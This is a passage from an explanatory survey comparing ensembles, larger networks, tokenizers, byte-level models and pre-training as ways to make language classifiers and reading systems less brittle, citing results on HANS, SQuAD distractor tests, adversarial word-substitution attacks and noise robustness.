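All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT, which might have made them unusually alike. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) therefore repeated the pre-training 25 times from different seeds, fine-tuned each copy several times, and compared the answers on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. Runs from the same pre-trained copy gave the same answer on 88.3% of these pairs, and runs from different copies on 81.9%, so separate pre-training makes ensemble members more diverse, but they still usually give the same answer. Accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pre-training seed. Separate pre-training also takes a lot of computing, about four and a half days per copy on 16 of Google's AI chips.

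Longer training may help more than extra members. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for three epochs, or passes through the training data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which used the same settings, notes that training beyond ten epochs significantly improves HANS scores. Training on examples like those in HANS also helped in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of sentences left out of training. As with BiDAF, though, the networks may have partly memorized the templates and could still fall back on the shortcuts in other cases.

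### Attacks that carry over between classifiers

Other researchers attack text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. They replace a few words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. If a replacement that fools one network rarely fools another, an ensemble should resist attacks designed to fool a single member.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how often texts altered to fool one classifier also fooled another, using 63 classifiers of news articles and film reviews. They collected 500 altered texts that had fooled one classifier and gave them to another. In one experiment on news articles, texts that fooled an LSTM (an older design that reads a sentence word by word) also fooled other LSTMs 45% of the time, convolutional networks (which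 scan short stretches of text) 35% of the time, and BERT-type models only 19% of the time. Texts that fooled a BERT-type model fooled LSTMs 36% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues then changed one feature of the attacked network at a time and compared the result with the transfer between two networks that differed only in random seed. Changing how the network split text into tokens had the largest effect. On news articles, different tokens lowered transfer by 29 percentage points, a different architecture by 20, different word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network) by 9 and a different number of layers by 7. These results imply that a deep ensemble, whose members differ only in random seed, is a poor choice for resisting transferred attacks. A mixture of networks that use words, word pieces and single characters as tokens should do better.

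However, the advantage of a mixture depends on the attack. The figures above come from a greedy attack, which replaces words one at a time in order of importance. With a genetic algorithm, which recombines successful sets of replacements over many rounds, the four features kept the same order of importance, but none lowered transfer by more than 5 points.

Attackers can use ensembles too. Yuan and colleagues found that altered texts made to fool a small ensemble fooled other networks more often than texts made to fool a single network. Adding members beyond six helped little. They also used a six-member ensemble to derive a list of word replacements that attackers can apply without querying the target. These replacements fooled the 63 classifiers 69% of the time on news articles and 88% of the time on film reviews. They fooled BERT-type models less often, at 33% and 58%.

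The list works because the classifiers learned the same accidental patterns from their training data. One entry replaces "toilet" with "bathroom" in negative reviews. "Toilet" was associated only with negative reviews there and "bathroom" only with positive ones, so the swap pushes a classifier towards "positive". Yuan and colleagues also made a list from such word counts alone, and it still succeeded 40% of the time on news and 79% on film reviews. Additional ensemble members trained on the same reviews would learn the same associations.

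### Training members to differ

Researchers can train ensemble members to differ instead of relying on random starts for variety. *PAD* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a well-trained classifier usually withstands most small changes to a text and fails on only a few. If each member fails on different changes, a vote should withstand nearly all of them.

Their method starts with one trained BERT or RoBERTa model and adds a small module that modifies its first attention layer in three different ways, giving three members. An attention layer determines how much each token draws on every other token. Training rewards the members for classifying correctly and for spreading their attention differently. To measure this difference for each token, the method treats the members' lists of attention scores as three arrows of equal length and calculates the squared volume of the shape they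 span. The volume is zero if two members attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, and largest if the arrows are at right angles. The module adds about 1% of the weights that three separate models would need.

On film reviews, the BERT version kept its ordinary accuracy of 90%, and its accuracy under attack rose by very different amounts:

| Attack | Single BERT | Three diverse members |
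|---|---|---|
| Typos in important words | 61.8% | 83.5% |
| Synonyms | 33.0% | 72.5% |
| Replacement words suggested by BERT | 26.4% | 73.0% |
| Look-alike characters, such as "!" for "i" | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| Rewritten sentence structure | 53.1% | 57.5% |

Ensembling produced large gains when the attack altered a few key words, since members that attend to different words are unlikely to fail together. The gains were small when the attack used look-alike characters or rewrote sentences. Yang and colleagues suggest that these attacks can produce texts unlike anything in the training data, which none of the members has learned to handle. Using five members instead of three added only about 2 points.

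*PAD* does not show how much of the gain came from training for diversity, because Yang and colleagues compared their method with a single model and four other defences, but not with a plain ensemble of three separately trained BERTs. All five attacks were also standard ones that were not designed against this defence.

Experiments on images suggest that attackers who take the defence into account can undo most of the benefit of an ordinary ensemble. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers by calculating which tiny pixel changes would most increase the error. Averaging several networks doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can differentiate the average too. Networks without special training, including an ensemble of two, somewhat resisted brief attacks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero under longer ones.

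Training the ensemble as if it were one model helped. At each training step, Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the averaged output and then adjusted both networks to withstand the altered images. This worked better than training each network against attacks separately and combining the networks afterwards. However, training against attacks lowered accuracy on ordinary images by roughly 10 percentage points.

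Text is harder to attack in this way because words can't change by tiny amounts, so the image results may not fully carry over. The closest comparison for text is AddAny, which repeatedly queried each reading system as a whole. Neither of the ensembles it targeted scored above 12.

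## Is an ensemble more robust than one larger network?

Running an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one of its members. The same computation could run a single network with about five times as many weights, because the computation needed for an answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If both learn from the same data, training also takes about the same amount of computation for each. An ensemble that beats its own members may therefore still be a poor use of computation if a single larger network does just as well.

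This comparison also needs a stricter measure, effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts. The ensemble in the earlier example scored 84 on the ordinary test and 65 with distracting sentences. It lost fewer points than a single network, but networks that score higher on the ordinary test may lose fewer points anyway. If single networks that score 84 on the ordinary test typically score 65 with the distractions, the ensemble is no more robust than they are. If they typically score 58, the ensemble has 7 points of effective robustness.

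### One line for ensembles and single networks

To measure effective robustness, researchers plot the accuracy of many single networks on data from another source against their accuracy on an ordinary test. Image classifiers tend to fall close to a line, and a network is effectively robust only if it lies above that line. Abe and colleagues drew such lines with 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 78 trained on the larger ImageNet. They then added ensembles of four networks that differed only in random seed. The out-of-distribution tests included newly collected photographs and images degraded by blur or fog.

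The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. Separate lines fitted to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed designs did no better, and the result was the same for the quality of the predicted probabilities. The ensembles beat their own members on unfamiliar pictures, but only by as much as their higher ordinary accuracy predicted.

Abe and colleagues also checked whether ensembling helps on different pictures than a larger network does. They compared an ensemble of four networks of the same design with a single wider network that had almost the same Brier score, and calculated how much each improved on one small network on each picture. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary pictures and 0.76 on out-of-distribution ones, which is about as similar as the improvements from two equally good ensembles.

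These data were all images, and language tests of the same kind are hard to find. *Simple is Better and Large is Not Enough* (2023) reports that ensembles of language models classified sentences more accurately than single models, but leaves their resistance to adversarial inputs to future work. The five pairs of reading systems from Jia and Liang's study allow a rough version of the test. Across the five single networks, each extra point of F1 on the original passages goes with about two extra points under AddOneSent. The line through these results predicts an average of 53 for the ensembles, but they averaged 48, and four of the five fell below the line. A line based on five networks of different designs is very uncertain, but the comparison shows no sign of effective robustness against distracting sentences. The ensembles' gains against random common words can't be checked this way, because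 only two designs were tested on them as both single networks and ensembles.

### When training text is scarce

The case for ensembles is stronger when there is plenty of computing power but little text to learn from. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power. They expect this question to matter more in future because web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

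The measure was loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3.43 means a typical (geometric mean) probability of e^(−3.43), or 3.2%.

With the standard method, repeating the text too often or making the model too large eventually raised the loss on new text, because the model overfitted, meaning it learned accidents of its training text. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with size, closely following the curve

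loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of weights in billions. As N grows, the second term approaches zero, so 3.43 is the fitted limit for ever larger single models. A model with 1.4 billion weights is already within about 0.04 of it. Kim and colleagues fitted similar curves for ensembles, with the number of members in place of the number of weights:

| Recipe | What grows without limit | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
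|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | nothing (best size found) | 3.75 | 2.4% |
| Strong weight decay | size of a single model | 3.43 | 3.2% |
| Members of 300 million weights | number of members | 3.34 | 3.5% |
| The same, with retuned members | number of members | 3.27 | 3.8% |
| Combined recipe | number and size of members | 3.17 | 4.2% |

Retuning meant training each member for more passes over the text with less weight decay. This made the members overfit more, which hurts a model used alone but improved a large ensemble.

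The limits are extrapolated from a few sizes, although the single-model estimate varied by no more than 0.02 between seeds. The advantage of ensembling doesn't depend on extrapolating the ensembles' results, because three members, with 900 million weights in total, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens in total, to match the limit of the combined recipe. For strong weight decay without ensembling, the factor is 2.29. Among models they actually trained, the factor was 3.75 for an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each and 2.09 for one such model.

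Distillation also preserved most of the gain in a single small model. An ensemble of eight 300-million-weight models had a loss of 3.32, while the best single model of that size had 3.57. Kim and colleagues had the ensemble generate text, mixed it with the original text and trained a new 300-million-weight model on the mixture. The new model's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the improvement while using an eighth of the computation to run. Its loss was also lower than the limit that models trained without a teacher approach as they get larger. This method still requires training all eight members and the new model, but only the new model has to run when a user asks a question.

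Models with lower loss also gave better answers. On three benchmarks of everyday physical reasoning and school science, the best ensemble beat the best model trained by the standard method by 9% on average, though some of that gain came from weight decay. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion weights, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A single model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained with the usual settings on all 73 billion available tokens averaged 39.2%.

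None of these results measure brittleness. The loss was measured on held-out text from the same source as the training text, and the benchmarks used ordinary questions, with no test of whether rewording them or adding a distracting sentence would change the answers.

In a follow-up, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found a similar advantage with even less text. They trained models for up to 40 passes over 100 million tokens, and ensembles of four had losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models with the same total number of weights. This margin may overstate what ensembling adds to a well-tuned model, because they trained the single models without weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had found large models need when text is scarce.

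Yang, Miao and Bordelon's theory explains why averaging helps when models train on repeated text. In a simplified model, after a certain point in training, the error that all members share levels off, while the part that varies between them keeps growing. Averaging reduces the varying part, so an ensemble can benefit from more passes over the text before overfitting outweighs learning. Their language models roughly followed this pattern, with ensembles reaching their lowest loss later than single models did.

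### When text is plentiful

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, after which the gains from more computing quickly shrank. Developers who still have fresh text can avoid much of the overfitting that makes averaging so useful, so a larger single model is usually better for them than an ensemble.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared ensembles of two or three models with single larger models, using several families of public models and small models of their own. They matched either the total number of weights or the total compute used for training. Matching compute allows the larger model to see more text. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

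The reason for the shrinking gap is that the two sources of improvement diminish at different rates. As with squared error, an ensemble's gain over its members' average loss depends on how much they disagree. If each member has N weights, this gain is roughly (1 − 1/M)·c·N^(−γ) for M members. A single model with M times as many weights improves on one member by a·N^(−α)·(1 − M^(−α)). Here a, c, α and γ are positive constants fitted to the measured losses. The ensemble wins when

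(1 − 1/M)·c·N^(−γ) > a·N^(−α)·(1 − M^(−α))

In the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, α was larger than γ, so the right-hand side shrinks faster as N grows. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually do better than one larger network, even with plentiful text. Nobody knows whether the trends will continue, and the estimate of α depends on how much of the loss is impossible for any model to remove, which is also uncertain.

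A very large ensemble is rarely worth the extra compute, because these trends imply that two members achieve half of the gain that an unlimited number would bring, and five achieve 80%.

Some ensembles had lower loss than the larger models on specialised material that was out-of-distribution for some of the models, including chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs. Members disagreed much more on this material, in some cases several times as much as on ordinary text, so averaging could correct more error. This is the best evidence here that ensembles of language models may have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs. But lower loss in predicting chess moves doesn't show that an ensemble would give the same answer to a reworded question.

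Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see their findings as contradicting the argument that larger single models can match ensembles. But both results can be right, because the studies make different comparisons. Abe and colleagues compared models with equal ordinary accuracy, regardless of the resources they required, while the language-model studies measured how low a loss is achievable with a given amount of text or computing. When text is scarce, an ensemble may achieve better ordinary performance than any single model trained from scratch could. If performance on unfamiliar inputs tracks ordinary performance in language models as it does in image classifiers, the ensemble would also do better on those inputs, but no better than a single model with the same ordinary score, if someone could build one.

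Ways of building an ensemble that use less compute lose much of the benefit. One method trains a single model part of the way, then continues training it several times with different data orders. According to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fitted curve, splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate runs would have. Members that shared most of their training and then trained only small add-on modules disagreed even less. Penalising members for agreeing did not help either, because it made them disagree more but also made each one worse, which largely cancelled the gain from the extra disagreement.

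### What one training run leaves out

Several small networks could learn more from the same text than one large network, even if the large network has room for everything they learned. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers an explanation for image classifiers, called the multi-view account. A picture of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of these features is enough to recognise it. A network that has learned one of them gets most of its training examples right, so further training does little to make it learn the others.

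Suppose there are two such features for each class. Both are visible in 80% of pictures, only the first in 10% and only the second in 10%. A network's random initial weights determine which feature it learns. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures, and once those are classified correctly they hardly change the weights. The network then memorises accidental details of the remaining 10% instead of learning the second feature, so it gets 100% of the training pictures right but only 90% of new ones. Another run may learn the other feature, and averaging the two networks' outputs then handles pictures that show only one feature, whichever it is. If each run is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that five runs all learn the same one is 1 in 16.

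In this account, averaging the networks' outputs can work where a vote fails. If a picture shows only a car's wheels, a network that learned wheels gives a strong signal for "car", while networks that learned headlights give only weak signals for any class, so the strong signal can determine the average.

The same account explains why distillation works. The correct label is just "car", and a network can produce it from one feature. An ensemble's output is more detailed. For example, if a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, the ensemble may give "cat" a small probability. To reproduce such details, the student network has to learn features it could otherwise have skipped.

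Allen-Zhu and Li tested these ideas on CIFAR-100, a small dataset of pictures in 100 classes. A typical network scored 76.4%, an ensemble of ten scored 81.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble scored 79.0%. When they joined ten networks and trained them together as one large model, it scored only 73.2%, so the ensemble's gain did not come only from having ten times as many weights. A network five times as wide as a single member scored 81.5%, but it has roughly 25 times as many weights as that member. On this dataset, then, the ensemble reached about the same accuracy as the wide network with fewer weights.

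Kim and colleagues suggest that the multi-view account also explains their results with language. They found that members made better ensembles when each overfitted more, which would fit the account because overfitting may lead members to learn different features. But they didn't check which features the members had learned.

Mathematical results on simpler models support the idea that feature learning matters. In a random-feature model, the early layers keep their random starting values and only the last layer learns. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that an infinite ensemble of such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model when the models have more features than training examples and no weight decay. This holds for every input, including unfamiliar ones. With a small amount of weight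 decay, the predictions remain nearly the same.

In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved that when weight decay is well tuned, splitting a fixed number of random features among several models always gives a higher expected error than putting them all in one. They suggest that when ensembles of other kinds of networks beat a single larger one, the cause is overfitting or feature learning. Kim and colleagues tuned their weight decay carefully, so overfitting is unlikely to explain all of their gain. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments also fit a distinction between random-feature models and networks that learn features. In random-feature models, but not in ordinary networks, training the ten members together beat the ensemble, and distillation failed.

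However, learning features doesn't guarantee a large gain. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under a mild condition, a majority vote can't reduce the error rate by a larger fraction than the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate. If members are wrong 20% of the time and two members disagree on 10% of examples, the ratio is 0.5, so the vote is still wrong at least 10% of the time. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary test examples and were wrong on about 16%, a ratio of about 0.4.

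Theisen and colleagues found that the ratio tends to be low when networks are large enough to get every training example right. When they fine-tuned the 25 BERT copies from *The MultiBERTs* on seven language tasks, the ratio was below 1 on every task and voting helped little. The training sets were small compared with the model, so scarce data alone doesn't make ensembling worthwhile. One likely difference from Kim and colleagues' experiments is that fine-tuning only had to adapt what BERT had already learned in pre-training.

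Allen-Zhu and Li's account assumes that the features are equally easy to learn, so that chance decides which one a network picks up. This matters for brittleness because a shortcut such as word overlap may be far easier to learn than the grammar that a competent reader relies on. Nearly every run would then learn the shortcut, and because it gives the right answer on most training examples, few examples would be left from which the network could learn anything else. Averaging more runs would not help, and a distilled student would probably learn the shortcut too. A larger network trained on the same examples could have the same problem, since extra weights don't change which examples the shortcut gets right.

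## Do better word representations, architectures or training help more than ensembling?

Researchers can try to improve a network without adding ensemble members or weights. They can change its pretraining, how it splits text into units, how it processes a sentence, or how much it learns from each training example. They have measured some of these changes on the same tests as ensembles, so we can compare the gains.

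### Two new representations on SQuAD

Older reading systems gave each word one fixed embedding, so "bank" had the same numbers in "river bank" as in "bank loan". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced ELMo, which computes a word's embedding from the whole sentence. It uses two language models trained together on about 30 million sentences. One reads forwards and predicts the next word, and the other reads backwards and predicts the previous one. Each word passes through an input layer and two further layers, and ELMo takes a weighted sum of what the layers produce:

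ELMo(k) = γ[s₀h₀(k) + s₁h₁(k) + s₂h₂(k)]

Here hⱼ(k) is the list of numbers that layer j produces for word k, the weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The language models stay fixed while the reading system learns the s values and γ for its task. Lower layers carry more information about grammar and higher layers carry more about meaning in context, so each task can use the mixture that suits it.

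Later that year, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, replaced the separate reading system. They picked 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, masked most of them, and trained a network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They then fine-tuned all the network's weights on each task.

Both papers give SQuAD scores for single systems and ensembles. The first two rows below are from the test set and the last two are from the development set, which researchers use while building a system.

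| Change | F1 before and after | Gain | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ELMo to one reading system | 81.1 → 85.8 | 4.7 | 25% |
| Combining 11 systems with ELMo | 85.8 → 87.4 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Replacing a system with ELMo by BERT-large | 85.6 → 90.9 | 5.3 | 37% |
| Combining 7 BERT-large networks | 90.9 → 91.8 | 0.9 | 10% |

The ensembles were added after the new representations, when less error remained, so the share of error removed (last column) is a fairer comparison than the points gained. Each new representation still removed more than twice the share that the ensemble after it did. BERT's ensemble also had an advantage over most, because its members differed in their pre-training checkpoints as well as their fine-tuning seeds. Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large, which has about three times as many weights, gained 2.4 points, more than combining seven BERT-large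 models did.

One good network could replace an ensemble of older ones. The best ensemble on the SQuAD leaderboard before BERT scored 91.7. A single BERT-large also trained on TriviaQA questions scored 91.8, and an ensemble of seven such models scored 93.2.

A new representation doesn't always beat ensembling by so much. On SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, ELMo raised accuracy by 0.7 points, from 88.0% to 88.7%, and ensembling five systems that used ELMo added another 0.6 points, bringing it to 89.3%.

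BERT differs from its predecessors in several ways, but one experiment isolates the effect of using context from both sides of a word. Devlin and colleagues trained two networks of BERT-base size on the same text, one predicting masked words from the words on both sides and the other predicting each word only from those before it. The first scored 87.9 on SQuAD and the second 77.8. Adding a bidirectional layer during fine-tuning raised the second network's score to 84.9, still 3 points below the first.

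All of these scores are in-distribution, so they can't tell us whether either representation made a system less brittle.

### Why typos are hard for a tokenizer

ELMo builds its first representation of a word from the word's characters, so it can represent a word it has never seen. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and most later language models also use a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for choosing such a vocabulary, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

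The model looks up an embedding for each token by its number in the vocabulary, and the number contains no information about spelling. A tokenizer might keep "harbour" whole but split "habrour" into "hab", "ro" and "ur", which have nothing to do with harbours. A typo that looks small to a person therefore gives the model a quite different input. A model can also use a word fluently and still struggle to swap two of its letters, because it has to learn each token's spelling indirectly.

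Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared damage to words with damage to characters. They took nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, and measured how well the similarity between two lists matched human judgements of how similar the sentences were. They then deleted a share ε of the words, or replaced a share ε of the characters at random. In both cases the scores closely followed

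score with noise / score without noise = e^(−kε)

where a larger k means a faster decline. For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models, so deleting 10% of the words left about 86% of the original score. For replaced characters, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, which leaves between 42% and 57% of the score when 10% of characters are wrong.

Tokenizers only partly explain the faster decline, because character noise also affects many more words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. The differences between models are better evidence of the tokenizer's effect. Models that shared a tokenizer differed much less under character noise than models with different ones, and a network that read single characters stayed robust after the same training. At equal values of ε, replacing characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting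 words.

These results suggest that a mixed ensemble could help with wrong characters, because models with different tokenizers reacted differently to them. Yuan and colleagues had similarly found that attacks carried over least between classifiers with different tokens. Combining the nine models would probably help less with missing words, which hurt them all almost equally.

Training can also reduce these errors. Tao and colleagues tested eight pre-trained networks, including BERT, and found that k for deleted words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. They then briefly trained all eight in the same way to produce similar lists for sentences with related meanings. Afterwards, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every network, whatever their design. Character noise still affected the eight networks quite differently. Adding noisy examples to the training data improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without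 lowering accuracy on clean text.

### Fourteen tokenizers, one model

Language models from different developers differ in too many ways to show what the tokenizer contributes. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (*TokSuite*, 2025) therefore trained 14 models with the same design and mixture of training data, and matching initial weights, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. The models had about a billion weights, not counting embeddings. Native speakers of five languages then altered simple questions that most of the models could answer, for example by adding typos or leaving out accents.

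The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model lost. The names refer to tokenizers, so the GPT-4o row is for a small model that used GPT-4o's tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Typos and other noise (English) | Spelling and grammar errors (English) | Styled characters | Average over all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 8% | 51% | 17% |
| XGLM | 12% | 10% | 11% | 22% |
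| ByT5 (single bytes) | 14% | 4% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 8% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 15% | 11% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken | 14% | 18% | 54% | 27% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 11% | 53% | 24% |

TokenMonster did best overall with only 32,000 tokens, all chosen from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it splits a given word in fewer ways. For instance, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them as one. But its accuracy on the unaltered questions was lower.

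Most models make errors on styled characters, such as letters inside circles, but a simple change can fix this. XGLM's tokenizer first converts these characters to plain letters. XGLM lost 11% of its accuracy, while the other 13 models each lost between 51% and 61%. A vote among those 13 would probably still get many of the questions wrong, and the conversion requires no extra model. However, a model with this tokenizer can't write styled characters.

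Larger models were barely more robust. With Llama-3.2's tokenizer, models with 300 million and 1 billion weights both lost 26% on average, and one with 7 billion lost 22%, although the larger models answered more of the original questions correctly. Commercial-scale models that had trained for far longer were only modestly better.

Another option, BPE dropout, keeps the tokenizer but skips some merges at random during training, so the same word appears as one token in one place and as several pieces in another. This should make the pieces that a typo produces more familiar to the model. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend further work on BPE dropout as a compromise between ordinary tokens and bytes.

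### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It reads text as the bytes that computers store, each with 256 possible values. A plain English letter takes one byte, so a typo changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word unchanged.

Character-level input doesn't guarantee robustness, however. Tao and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk in which character-level translation systems were highly sensitive to typos and scrambled letters. Byte-level models also have to process sequences at least four times as long as those of token-based models. ByT5, an early byte-level model, handled noise better than token-based models but needed a great deal of computation because it had to relate every byte to every other.

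Newer designs group the bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, a large one processes the patches, and another small one turns the result back into bytes. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model with 8 billion weights that starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Its developers tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They altered the text in five ways, such as deleting 10% of the characters or randomly changing capitals. The model scored about 8 points higher on average than a token-based model trained on the same data. It also beat Llama 3.1, a token-based model trained on about 16 times as much data.

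On CUTE, a test of spelling and of editing words and letters, the byte-level model led both token-based models by more than 25 points. It answered "taht" when asked to swap the "h" and the "a" in "that", while a token-based Llama 3 model answered "that". On all seven tests of ordinary text, the two kinds of model scored within 2 points of each other when given equal training on a smaller amount of data.

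Later results cast some doubt on the spelling advantage of byte-level models. In Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues' *Bolmo* (2025), the token-based Olmo 3 scored 56.9% on CUTE, while three existing byte-level models, including a Byte Latent Transformer, scored between 50.8% and 54.2%. With enough training, a token-based model can apparently learn a lot about spelling.

Minixhofer and colleagues then converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model, using less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. The converted model, Bolmo, scored 78.6% on CUTE, partly because its training data included exercises like those in the test. Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo after extra training on the same data, so the exercises don't explain the whole gain. Bolmo averaged 48.9% on mathematics, down from Olmo 3's 55.3%, but stayed within 2 points of Olmo 3 on most other groups of tests. Much of the drop seems to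 come from the additional training, because Olmo 3 also got worse when its training continued.

Two smaller studies also support using bytes. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a byte-level model with flexible patches coped better with typos and changes of case than token-based models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's embedding from its bytes, so tokens with similar spellings get similar embeddings. In a model with 124 million weights, typos changed the predicted next token less often with these embeddings than with ordinary ones, but the test used only 110 pairs of prompts and one training run.

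Slow training is still an obstacle for byte-level models. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) estimates that its byte-level model may train up to twice as slowly as a standard one, and didn't test it beyond the equivalent of 1.3 billion weights. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still struggle to match token-based ones in training efficiency and in performance on other tasks. At the end of 2025, all leading language models still used tokens.

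### Pre-training and unfamiliar text

Networks can also be brittle on correctly spelled text from a new source. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared older networks with pre-trained transformers. A transformer, the design behind BERT and nearly all current language models, relates every token in a text to the others through attention. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ten models on long film reviews by amateurs to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then tested them on short remarks by professional critics. Word2vec and GloVe are sets of fixed word embeddings.

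| Network | Amateur reviews (in-distribution) | Critics' remarks (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT-base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| BERT-large | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.3% | 91.0% |

BERT-base was half a point better than the LSTM with GloVe on the familiar reviews, but nearly 8 points better on the unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on the familiar reviews doesn't explain that larger lead, so this looks like effective robustness, which Abe and colleagues did not find in ensembles of image classifiers.

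The advantage of pretrained transformers over networks with word2vec depends on how the source of the text changes. When trained on the critics' remarks and tested on amateur reviews, BERT-base and the convolutional network with word2vec both lost 4.4 points. The networks differed most when rating how similar two sentences are, a task scored by correlation with human ratings. When the sentences changed from captions of photographs to captions of videos, the score of an LSTM with word2vec fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's stayed at 94.

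It is hard to say which part of pre-training makes networks more robust. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe's embeddings were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on roughly 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied text helps, since RoBERTa trained on more data than BERT-large and was more robust. Larger versions of BERT and of a related network, ALBERT, scored higher than smaller ones, but their scores fell about as much on unfamiliar text. A smaller network distilled from BERT was sometimes less robust than BERT, so distilling an ensemble to save computing could also reduce robustness without ordinary tests revealing the loss.

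Pre-trained transformers are also better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which was an original aim of deep ensembles. Hendrycks and colleagues flagged an input as unfamiliar whenever a network's confidence fell below a threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. This also flagged 33% of the familiar inputs with BERT-base, compared with 92% with an LSTM using word2vec, a rate that makes the flag almost useless.

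However, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on datasets that contained some errors and found the pre-trained transformers less robust than the older designs.

### Pre-training and the tests built to fool readers

Jia and Liang's distracting sentences are a harder test than a change of source. AddOneSent gives the best comparison because it adds the same sentences for every system. An updated single BiDAF scored 80.6 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 53.9 with the distracting sentences. In Sanh, Wolf and colleagues' *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), BERT-base scored 88.7 and 58.8.

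BERT's gain of 4.9 points with distractions is much larger than the average gain of 0.9 from the 2017 ensembles. But the distractions lowered BERT's score by 29.8 points and BiDAF's by only 26.7. Like ensembling, pre-training therefore raised scores both with and without distractions here, but did not reduce the drop between them. In the 2017 results, however, Mnemonic Reader, a separately designed model, had a smaller drop.

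The improvement is clearer on HANS. An older network without BERT's pre-training scored 50.6%, no better than guessing, while BERT-base scored 62.4%. Size also helped on the pairs where the shortcuts fail. A tiny BERT with 4 million weights got 0.4% of these pairs right, and BERT-base, with 110 million, got 26.7%. BERT-base still follows the shortcuts on most of them.

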